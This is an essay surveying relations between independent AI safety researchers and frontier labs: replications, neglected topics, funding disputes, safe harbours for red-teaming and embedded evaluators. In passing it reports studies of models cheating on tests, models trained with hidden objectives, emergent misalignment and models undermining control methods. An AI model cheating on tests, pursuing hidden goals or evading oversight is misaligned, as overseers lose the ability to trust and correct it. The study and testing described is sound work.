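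Labs can also adopt new methods quickly. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* says that its author first reacted to the system card for Claude Mythos by thinking that only the labs, a few other companies and the American and Chinese governments could still make a difference. The author became more hopeful on seeing that Anthropic had looked for misbehaviour with activation verbalizers, which put a model's internal activity into words and were based on a recent paper. A recent method can come from a lab's own staff as easily as from outsiders, so this is better evidence that labs adopt methods quickly than that they are open to outside ideas.

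Outside work that changed how a lab trains its models is harder to find. A promising candidate is *inoculation prompting*, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced. If the training data includes code that cheats on tests, they add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to cheat. The model then learns to cheat when asked and is less likely to cheat otherwise. This worked in four experimental settings without much weakening the abilities they wanted the model to learn. The team included Anthropic fellows, participants in the MATS training programme, a Redwood Research employee and two Anthropic employees, so people at a lab knew about the method from the start.

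All this shows that labs use outside work, but not that outsiders must take their problems from the labs to be useful. METR persuaded the labs to take up a proposal of its own. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing, in 2023, the idea of policies in which companies set out how they will keep the risks of their models acceptable. One company piloted the first such policy that September, and METR later counted twelve.

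Labs have also adopted older academic work. Companies have published less on bias than universities have, and Anthropic tests for social bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers at New York University developed. By January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using probes to catch attempts to get past their models' safeguards, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had described linear probes in 2016 as a way to understand what the layers of a network do.

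A result that a lab uses may also make little difference if the lab would soon have produced it anyway. Suppose a lab has a 40 per cent chance of using an outsider's work on a problem from its own list, but a 70 per cent chance of solving the problem itself within the year. The outsider then has a 12 per cent chance of making a difference (0.4 × 0.3). On a problem the lab is ignoring, the chance of use might be only 15 per cent, but if the lab has a 10 per cent chance of solving it alone, the outsider has a 13.5 per cent chance of making a difference (0.15 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the best problems to take from a lab's list are those it lacks the staff to solve.

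### Outsiders can check the labs' claims

If many researchers use the same models, they can compare results and repeat each other's experiments. That works best with open weights. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) explains that a company can change a closed model without telling anyone, and then nobody can repeat an earlier study of it.

Anthropic's work on introspection shows what outsiders can add. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own internal activity. The experimenter finds the pattern for a concept such as bread by comparing the model's activity on prompts about bread with its activity on neutral prompts. The experimenter then tells the model that a "thought" may be injected, adds the pattern to its activity, and asks whether it detects a thought and what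 it is about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, but several teams repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts, including Anthropic's original 50. With a concept injected, Qwen reported a thought in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent answers and named the right concept in 1 to 14 per cent, depending on the layer. It reported none in 30 trials without an injection.

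So the effect was real in other models, but the wrong answers suggested a different explanation. When Qwen detected a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. If it could identify the thought, we would expect its mistakes to be related to the right answer, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is. In their view, the models name the right concept only because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it.

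They also asked Qwen questions to which the answer was obviously no. At one setting, an injection led it to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes could explain some of the effect but not all of it.

A second check gave a less favourable result. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Replacing them there with a feature for another word changed how the next line ended, while doing so anywhere else had no effect. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried the same replacement on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using a single consumer graphics chip. The features came from six public sets of cross-layer transcoders,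 whose features can act on several later layers.

In these models, too, the replacement worked at only one position, but it was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break in one version of the experiment, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, without changing the rhyme. Jacopin then dropped the transcoders and copied the model's entire internal state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin didn't call this a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models.

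Neither check directly tests whether Anthropic was right about Claude, because Lederman and Mahowald studied Qwen and Llama, and Jacopin studied small models. Both are useful tests of how far Anthropic's claims generalise, but only Anthropic can repeat the original experiments.

Researchers who share a tool also share its faults. In 2024 Anthropic researchers introduced a way to compare two models with a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that learns features from both at once. It seemed to sort features neatly into those found only in the original model, only in its chat version, or in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that this division came from the way the crosscoder was trained. A different training method gave chat-only features that did help explain the chat model's behaviour.

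Suppose 20 groups each build their own tool, and each tool has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. On average two groups will be wrong, and the other 18 can notice the disagreement. If all 20 share one tool with the same chance of a flaw, there is a 10 per cent chance that they are all wrong. The expected number of flawed studies is still two, but the results all agree even when they are wrong. To find a flaw, someone has to test the tool itself, or use a method that doesn't need it, as Jacopin did.

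### Do free tools widen research or narrow it?

Free tools can draw researchers to a lab's methods, but they can also let people work on a subject who otherwise couldn't. The best evidence comes from genetics. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on the methods for engineering two kinds of laboratory mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers alter a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco mice are prone to cancer. DuPont restricted how academics could use the mice and claimed rights over later discoveries. At the end of the decade it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics free licences, dropped those claims, and made the mice available through a nonprofit, the Jackson Laboratory.

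Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements as a natural experiment. They counted yearly citations, until 2006, to 2,171 papers that had each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the researchers used the others to estimate what would have happened without the agreements. After about two years, citations to the papers on the newly opened mice were 30 per cent higher than expected, and the effect grew with time.

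For each mouse, Murray and colleagues also separated authors, institutions, subject keywords and journals that had never appeared in its citations before from those that had:

| Change after the agreements | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13%, possibly chance |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Subject keywords | +26% | No clear change |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

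Most of the growth therefore came from newcomers, who used the mice to study new subjects. The kind of restriction mattered too. Academics could already get Onco mice, so the Onco agreement mainly freed them from DuPont's claims on later work, and citations in applied journals rose by 57 per cent. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and after their agreement citations in basic research journals more than doubled, though that figure is based on only 28 mice. In the published version, Murray and colleagues (2016) also report that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that free tools stop people from making their own.

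However, the study measured variety among the users of each mouse, not across biology as a whole. A scientist who took up a Cre-lox mouse in 2001 had presumably been working on something else in 1998. If many such scientists left rare subjects for the same few mice, biology as a whole would have become less varied, even though the users of each mouse became more varied.

Open-weight models are the AI releases most like the mice, because a researcher can use one to study almost anything by almost any method. The introspection replication fits the pattern, since Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, took their starting question from Anthropic but brought ideas to it from outside AI. They compared the models' mistakes with an influential account of how people misreport their own reasons.

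Unlike a mouse, an SAE or an automated testing tool includes part of the method. Someone who downloads Gemma Scope also accepts Google DeepMind's choice of how to divide a model's activity into features. People can still use it for new purposes, such as research on proteins, but Jacopin's results show how much the details of a method can matter. On one small Qwen model, swapping one injected feature for another raised the effect from 3.5 times the starting probability to almost 34,000 times.

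Murray and colleagues' theory also assumes that academics can choose their own direction once they have the mice. A researcher whose grant specifies the topic has less room to explore. So a lab that wants to widen research would do better to release models with few conditions than to release a finished method together with money for using it.

### Does useful safety research need frontier models?

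If safety researchers need the newest models to learn much, outsiders have good reason to follow the labs, which have those models first. Anthropic's founders wanted to build frontier models partly to study them, and Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models. Critics reply that companies can use this argument as an excuse to build ever more powerful systems, and that researchers still have plenty to learn from weaker ones.

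Some behaviour does appear only in larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that is planning to write "accountant" must first choose "an" instead of "a", and the larger models were better at this kind of planning. Someone who studied only the smallest ones would have missed it. But anyone can download the 14-billion-parameter model, and the two models in Lederman and Mahowald's study are far larger. Researchers who need a bigger model therefore often don't need a lab's best one.

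A 2026 analysis on an online forum tried to measure how often researchers need frontier models. The author had a language model score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by whether the central result depended on one:

| What the central result needed | Share |
|---|---|
| No AI model | 12.4% |
| A model behind the frontier | 52.0% |
| A model behind the frontier, though stronger ones helped | 32.9% |
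| A frontier model | 2.7% |

Among the most-cited quarter, the last figure was 7.3 per cent. The author checked only ten of the scores by hand, agreeing exactly with five and differing by one level on the rest. None of the disagreements involved the last category, so nobody has tested how accurately the language model recognised work that needed the frontier.

A more serious problem with using published papers as evidence is that they leave out worthwhile research that outsiders couldn't do. Suppose outsiders have 200 good ideas, half of which need a frontier model. If they can get suitable access for only five of those, they will publish 105 papers, and under 5 per cent of the papers will have needed a frontier model, even though half of the ideas did.

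Lab staff have the frontier access that outsiders lack, but only 6.1 per cent of the labs' papers needed a frontier model. Labs may keep more of that kind of work private, but the figure makes it hard to believe that most useful safety research depends on frontier access.

The gain varies by subject. None of the theoretical work needed a frontier model, and about 86 per cent of the interpretability papers needed only weaker models or none, so outsiders in those subjects can set their own agenda. Work on controlling and monitoring models had the highest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9 per cent, because a weak model is a poor test of the safeguards. Automating safety research with AI may also require frontier models, since a better model should do better research. But one person who wanted to start an outside organisation for this argued that outsiders get new models early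 enough, and that the bottleneck was building the software around them.

Researchers who need a frontier model can still ask their own questions if the lab lets them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's restrictions affected independent evaluations of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic screened evaluators' prompts for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and the system refused some and sent others to a weaker model. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so some evaluators held back their private test questions.

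## Which questions are neglected?

Researchers who can choose their own questions still need a way to tell which ones others have neglected. They often count papers, but a question with few papers may be unimportant, or too hard for more work to achieve anything. A question is neglected only if it matters, someone could make progress on it, and it gets less work than it deserves. If labs ignore such a question, the harm depends on whether outsiders ignore it too.

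Agent foundations shows why an area's share of papers can be a misleading measure of neglect. Researchers in this area look for exact definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation, in the hope that people could then design AI systems on firmer principles. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the area's share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The share could fall that far without anyone leaving, since six papers are 17.6 per cent of 34 but 0.6 per cent of 1,000. If people did leave, they may have been right that the work was getting nowhere.

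### A forecast from 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to predict which kinds of safety research the labs would leave to others. They searched for papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept only the 80 papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also listed two approaches that outsiders had begun to explore but for which they found no lab papers.

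Labs don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a lab would gain from each approach. It might improve its reputation, find it easier to comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. From these incentives they made tentative predictions for the next few years:

| Approach | Lab papers | Expected change in the labs' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | No large fall |
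| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little increase |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little increase |
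| Control | 0 | Some increase |

*Model organisms of misalignment* are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, as biologists study diseases in mice. Delaney and colleagues thought labs had several reasons to avoid this work. Customers would hardly notice the results, news of a deliberately deceptive model might alarm the public, and the findings could encourage regulation. A court might also be more likely to find a lab negligent if the lab had documented a fault and its product later caused harm.

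*Multi-agent safety* concerns harm that arises when AI systems interact. In 2010, for example, trading programs that reacted to one another helped cause a crash in which the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. But Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as labs developed more agents.

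*Safety by design* means replacing today's neural networks with kinds of AI that people have stronger reasons to trust. One approach is to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk stays below a set limit, and another is agent foundations. The work could take many years, and the first systems would probably be less capable than the labs' existing products.

### How the forecast turned out

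The prediction about model organisms proved wrong within a year. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. In June OpenAI published its study of emergent misalignment, and two Google DeepMind researchers co-authored *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Outsiders studied the subject too, and one of them, the nonprofit Truthful AI, had discovered emergent misalignment first.

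Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this by pointing out that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue that work regardless of the company's incentives. But they left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of topics. They probably also underestimated how useful the research would be, since a developer has a commercial reason to find out how flawed training data could accidentally make its own model malicious.

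The prediction about multi-agent safety is harder to judge, partly because the count of zero was too low. Google DeepMind already had a team for game theory and multi-agent systems, and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues knew about this work, but it fell outside their search. Since then, Anthropic has included multi-agent problems in its recommendations to outsiders, and Google DeepMind researchers have written about markets in which AI agents trade with each other.

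Governments have taken up the subject too. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Its steering committee had a member from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. So multi-agent safety is no longer obscure, but its inclusion in an official report doesn't show how many people are researching it.

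The prediction about safety by design has held up best of the three. OpenAI has trained small networks with most of their connections removed, which makes their workings easier to trace, but they are still neural networks. Outsiders have filled part of the gap. By 2024 a British government agency had committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and in 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop a safer alternative to today's agents. Agent foundations has had less support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once the main center for this research, had moved away from it by 2024 because it doubted that results would come in time.

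Delaney and colleagues were also right to expect that labs would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. All three labs had taken it up by 2025.

These few cases suggest that labs are more likely to ignore a topic if they couldn't use the results on the models they already sell. They could use results from control research this way, but not from safety by design. This test predicted neglect better than guesses about bad publicity and lawsuits did. A proper check would repeat the original search on papers published since August 2024. Until someone does that, funders should be wary of any list of neglected topics more than about a year old.

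Acting on a wrong forecast doesn't always waste money, however. A funder who believed this one and paid for outside work on model organisms in autumn 2024 would have supported the subject just before the labs began to build on outsiders' findings.

### What experts thought was worth funding

A second IAPS project measured importance and tractability, which paper counts leave out. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues drew up a list of 105 technical areas. They asked researchers to choose subjects they knew about and say, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

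- *Importance*: solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score for promise, with a maximum of 25. The ranking included these areas:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | People who rated importance |
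|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 7 | Multi-agent measures and tests | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 7 |
| 22 | Model organisms of misalignment | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| 45 | AI designs that allow proofs of safety | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
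| 59 | How an agent can reason about a world that contains it | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |

Five of the survey's top 18 areas concerned multi-agent safety. The labs had published little under that heading, so it was probably neglected in 2024. The evidence that safety by design was neglected is weaker. Experts disagreed more about AI designs that allow proofs of safety than about any other area, so the survey can't show whether the labs were wrong to ignore these designs.

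The exact ranks mean little, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part. The tests on weapons received only three importance ratings, which must have been 5, 5 and 4. If the 4 had been a 2, the area would have fallen from 2nd place to 14th. Respondents also mostly rated subjects close to their own work, and they may have favoured those subjects.

A high score also doesn't show that a question is neglected, because O'Brien and colleagues did not ask how much work was already under way. For 2025, Arb Research lists only six papers on testing models for weapons knowledge, compared with 34 on testing their abilities more generally. But labs and government institutes run many weapons tests and have good reason to keep the details private, so the number of papers is a poor guide to how much work is being done.

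The survey's omissions matter as much as its rankings. O'Brien and colleagues excluded policy and governance from the start, and 29 of the 105 areas received too few ratings to rank, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The labs have an obvious interest in one of the unranked areas, how to prevent AI from concentrating power.

The tractability test also counted against slow or expensive work. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the security company Irregular, similarly describes many of the most important priorities as among the hardest to carry out. A survey designed like this could easily miss the neglect of everyday harms and of theory that might take decades. Two groups of critics believe that the field neglects these subjects.

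### The complaint about present harms

Research funding is shifting from AI's current harms to long-term, speculative threats, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026). The Coalition's members are independent researchers who don't take money from large technology companies. Bridgwater (2025), in *Public Interest Tech Research Vs. Corporate Studies*, reported that the Coalition had more than 471 members in over 45 countries, including scholars, civil society researchers, technologists and journalists.

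The Coalition blames American politics as well as the technology industry. US government bodies have cut grants, and foundations fear lawsuits and other retaliation from the Trump administration if they fund research on subjects such as disinformation or discrimination. The remaining funders tend to have close ties to Silicon Valley, and the Coalition thinks they care more about preventing remote existential harms than about questioning the power of AI companies. It complains that funders are spending heavily on the study of AI sentience while research on manipulation, criminal profiling, biased decisions and job losses lacks funding.

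The Coalition's evidence includes a survey of its members. Of the independent AI researchers who responded, 72 per cent named AI developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work, and 55 per cent of respondents said their personal safety was getting worse. Neither figure shows where the money went. The Coalition's announcement omits the number of respondents, and people who join a group that defends independent research are probably more likely than others to have had trouble doing it.

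The Coalition announced in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* that 85 per cent of researchers in the previous year's survey considered funding their most significant challenge. Members could be short of money because funders had switched to existential risk, or because funders had left technology research altogether.

Suppose a government cancels a $2 million programme on disinformation in the same year that a donor gives an extra $2 million to alignment research. Long-term risks now receive a larger share of the total, but nobody has moved money from one subject to the other, and no lab caused the cut. To find out whether money is moving, someone would have to follow the same funders for several years. Both halves of the Coalition's claim are plausible. Safety funding has grown quickly, and in April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants for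 research on misinformation, but the labs' wealth can explain only the growth in safety funding.

Published papers don't yet show a shift away from the best-known ethical subjects. *Whose Safety?* reports that fairness stayed near 40 per cent of ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, and privacy near 22 per cent. These shares wouldn't reveal a decline in ethics research as a whole, and papers can appear years after the grants that paid for them.

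The same data show that some subjects are missing from the main machine-learning conferences. At two of these, NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy. Papers on governance, accountability and public participation appear mostly at two specialist conferences, FAccT and AIES. A student who follows only the larger conferences could easily conclude that AI ethics is mainly about privacy. Other gaps exist in both university and company research. Only 6 per cent of university papers on generative AI, and 4 per cent of company papers, mention the high-risk uses and problems that Strauss and colleagues searched for.

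### The complaint about easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) makes almost the opposite complaint, that most alignment researchers choose problems they can solve over the ones that humanity's survival probably depends on. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the hard problem in an essay that Wentworth recommends. An AI system might suddenly become capable in many new areas at once, while whatever had kept it safe stopped working. If so, methods tested only on weaker systems could fail just when failure would be catastrophic.

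Wentworth's main explanation is selection. One researcher might spend a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers, correctly realise that she is getting nowhere, and move to another subject. Another might work on debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person judges them. He gets modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Eventually the field would consist mostly of people like him, whether or not debate addresses the main danger. This resembles the selection by industry that Holman and Bruner described, but these funders reward visible progress rather than methods that suit a company.

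Wentworth thinks labs also select ideas. In his hypothetical example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI needs a safety strategy and consults two respected thinkers. One thinker's theory implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's theory could be stretched to justify racing. The executive adopts the second theory, and the version that spreads through the company is even more convenient than the original. A lab could influence the field's theories this way without paying any outsider to change their mind.

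Wentworth also suspects that newcomers avoid the hard problems because they can't see where to start. As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a largely separate community.

Wentworth takes the essay's central claim for granted and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible work on tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. Another found the streetlight comparison and the idea of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers could also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

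Theory may also have declined for reasons unrelated to the labs. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had promoted agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which convinced many people that any similar approach was doomed. If they dropped the subject only because the institute did, they were herding, but they were following a nonprofit rather than a lab.

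The view that labs neglect theory has some support. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a page by a fund that supports outside researchers, lists alignment theory among the subjects that labs largely ignore. The fund has an interest in saying so. Its list also includes robustness to attacks, but Delaney and colleagues found ten lab papers on robustness and suspected that labs kept more of that work private. Others doubt that theory deserves more attention. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress with neural networks has come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and expects progress on alignment to come the same way.

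### What would decide between the complaints?

The Coalition and Wentworth agree that people choose research for reasons other than its importance, and that people who want to build AI quickly favour ideas that don't get in their way. Both could also be right about what is missing. *Whose Safety?* found that work on threats, defence, robustness and limits on what models can do grew from 18 to 60 per cent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, as researchers turned to chatbots. Wentworth would probably consider much of that work too focused on current systems, and most of it has little to do with discrimination or job losses. More safety funding could therefore leave both dissatisfied.

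The main disagreement is about which harms matter, and it would help to compare them on one scale. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* presents experts' estimates of the severity and likelihood of 24 AI risks. But a funder also needs to know how far research would reduce each risk.

Suppose a present harm costs $5 billion a year, and a $10 million project would reduce it by 1 per cent, saving $50 million a year. To save as much on average, a project to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by five in a million each year. Nobody can measure such a small change in such an uncertain risk, so two careful funders could look at the same evidence and choose different projects. That uncertainty is a reason to fund some of each, but it doesn't determine how much each should get.

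Wentworth's complaint is somewhat easier to test. Researchers could take safety methods developed on today's models and apply them, unchanged, to much more capable ones. If the methods kept working, the research Wentworth criticizes would look more worthwhile. If they failed in ways that theorists had predicted, Wentworth's case would be stronger. Success would not be conclusive, though, because Soares expects the methods to fail suddenly, perhaps after years of seeming to work.

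### Questions whose answers could count against the labs

Both complaints suggest that the field will neglect research that might show the labs should change course. The most important example is research on whether the labs should slow or stop their development of AI. A lab may support slowing the whole industry and still have little reason to study whether it should stop on its own.

Researchers are studying the subject, however. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites several recent papers on it, including *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and *Agreements Have a Clock*, which is about verifying that developers are holding back.

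It also cites *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth, and when it should stop. The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. If they value it little, even very fast growth justifies only a small risk. But if AI also helps people live much longer, they might reasonably accept more risk. The model can therefore support either side, depending on assumptions that people can debate openly.

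Economists can't settle the question without technical evidence, because the benefit of a six-month delay depends on how much safer researchers could make a system in that time. The subtitle of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, *Pacing AI under Uncertain Safety Productivity*, refers to uncertainty about this. Technical researchers could try to reduce that uncertainty by recording how quickly they make progress on different safety problems when given extra time, people and computing power. This seems a better candidate for a neglected question than the general case for slowing down, because it matters to the decision and someone could start work on it now.

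Outsiders also assess the labs' own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is one example, and it cites other outside ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Like the economists, people who assess these policies can do much of their work from published documents, without a lab's permission.

Outsiders have more trouble finding out how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, because the companies hold the records.

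## Can researchers who need the labs' cooperation stay independent?

Researchers have to ask the company for access to study those records, and it can refuse or set conditions. Suppose a university group wants to know how often a chatbot's safeguards fail when teenagers ask about self-harm. In one month the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers, and the company's filter catches 60 of them.

The company might offer its records only if the group studies homework help instead. It might accept the original question but supply only the conversations that its filter flagged. However honest the group was, it would then see only the 60 dangerous answers that the filter caught and never learn about the 40 that the filter missed. Or the company might supply everything but require the group to leave those 40 out of its paper.

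Depending on a lab's cooperation can affect which questions researchers ask, what they find and what they publish. Evidence about one of these effects is only weak evidence about the others. An evaluator who publishes harsh criticism of a lab is clearly free to criticise it, but may have studied only what the lab was willing to show.

### What outsiders need from the labs

An outsider who studies open weights needs nobody's consent. For closed models, the company controls most of what a researcher might want:

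| What the outsider needs | What it helps to study | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test a product | Whether people can get past its safeguards | Which tests its terms of service forbid, and whose accounts to close |
| Early access to a model | Faults that the company could fix before release | When testing starts and how long it lasts |
| Model internals | Why the model produced an output | Whether anyone outside may see them, and where |
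| Usage data | Harm to real users | Which records to hand over, and in what form |
| Training records and staff interviews | How the company uses its own unreleased models | Which requests to grant and what to keep confidential |

Some conditions are reasonable, because users' conversations are private and a description of a working attack can help attackers. But the same conditions can hide embarrassing facts, and an outsider often can't tell which of these is the reason for a refusal. This helps explain why 72 per cent of the independent AI researchers in the Coalition's survey named lack of transparency as a major barrier.

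The terms have sometimes been strict. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this and said that no other report on its website had required such approval. OpenAI already reviewed its own staff's papers in a similar way.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

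Testing a product that is already on sale requires the least cooperation, but companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which many safety tests involve. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would reproduce frames from well-known films.

Southen was one of the authors of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They asked AI companies to make two promises:

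- *A legal safe harbour*: the company would not take legal action against good-faith safety research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws.
- *A technical safe harbour*: the company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing safeguards looks much like someone trying to misuse the model. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted organisations vouch for researchers, and offer a fair way to appeal account closures. Some companies already ran programmes for outside researchers, but they chose the participants themselves and so could favour people whose questions they liked.

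Before the proposal came out, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its existing promise to security researchers to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear exactly what those phrases covered. In August 2024 Anthropic offered selected outsiders up to $15,000 for finding ways around its safeguards. Such rewards bring in more testers, but the company decides which flaws to pay for.

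Researchers also asked the US government for protection. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting them from the law against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms and not from that law. In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group repeated the call for safe harbours, so the companies evidently hadn't solved the problem.

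Since then, some restrictions have grown, including the filters and prompt-retention rules that hampered independent tests of Claude Fable 5. A full safe harbour would help protect researchers from account bans and lawsuits, but it wouldn't give them access to a company's usage data or to models before release.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 two labs began letting evaluators work on their premises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this in September, and Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access.

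Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. This is much better than needing a company's approval for the whole report.

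Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, its evaluators are SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, announced in 2025, to help other companies use Claude. An evaluator can therefore own no shares in a company and still have a strong business reason not to displease it.

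In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The agreements also cover disputes, conversations with employees, and conflicts of interest.

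The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of the promise and seemed to be retreating from it.

The projects differ in how much OpenAI's own work determines the question they study. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks on-site reviewing the tests OpenAI already uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar faults. They can point out what those tests miss, but they start from a list of tests that OpenAI wrote. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors,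 under control. Apollo has studied deception by AI models since it began in 2023, so it brought this question to the project.

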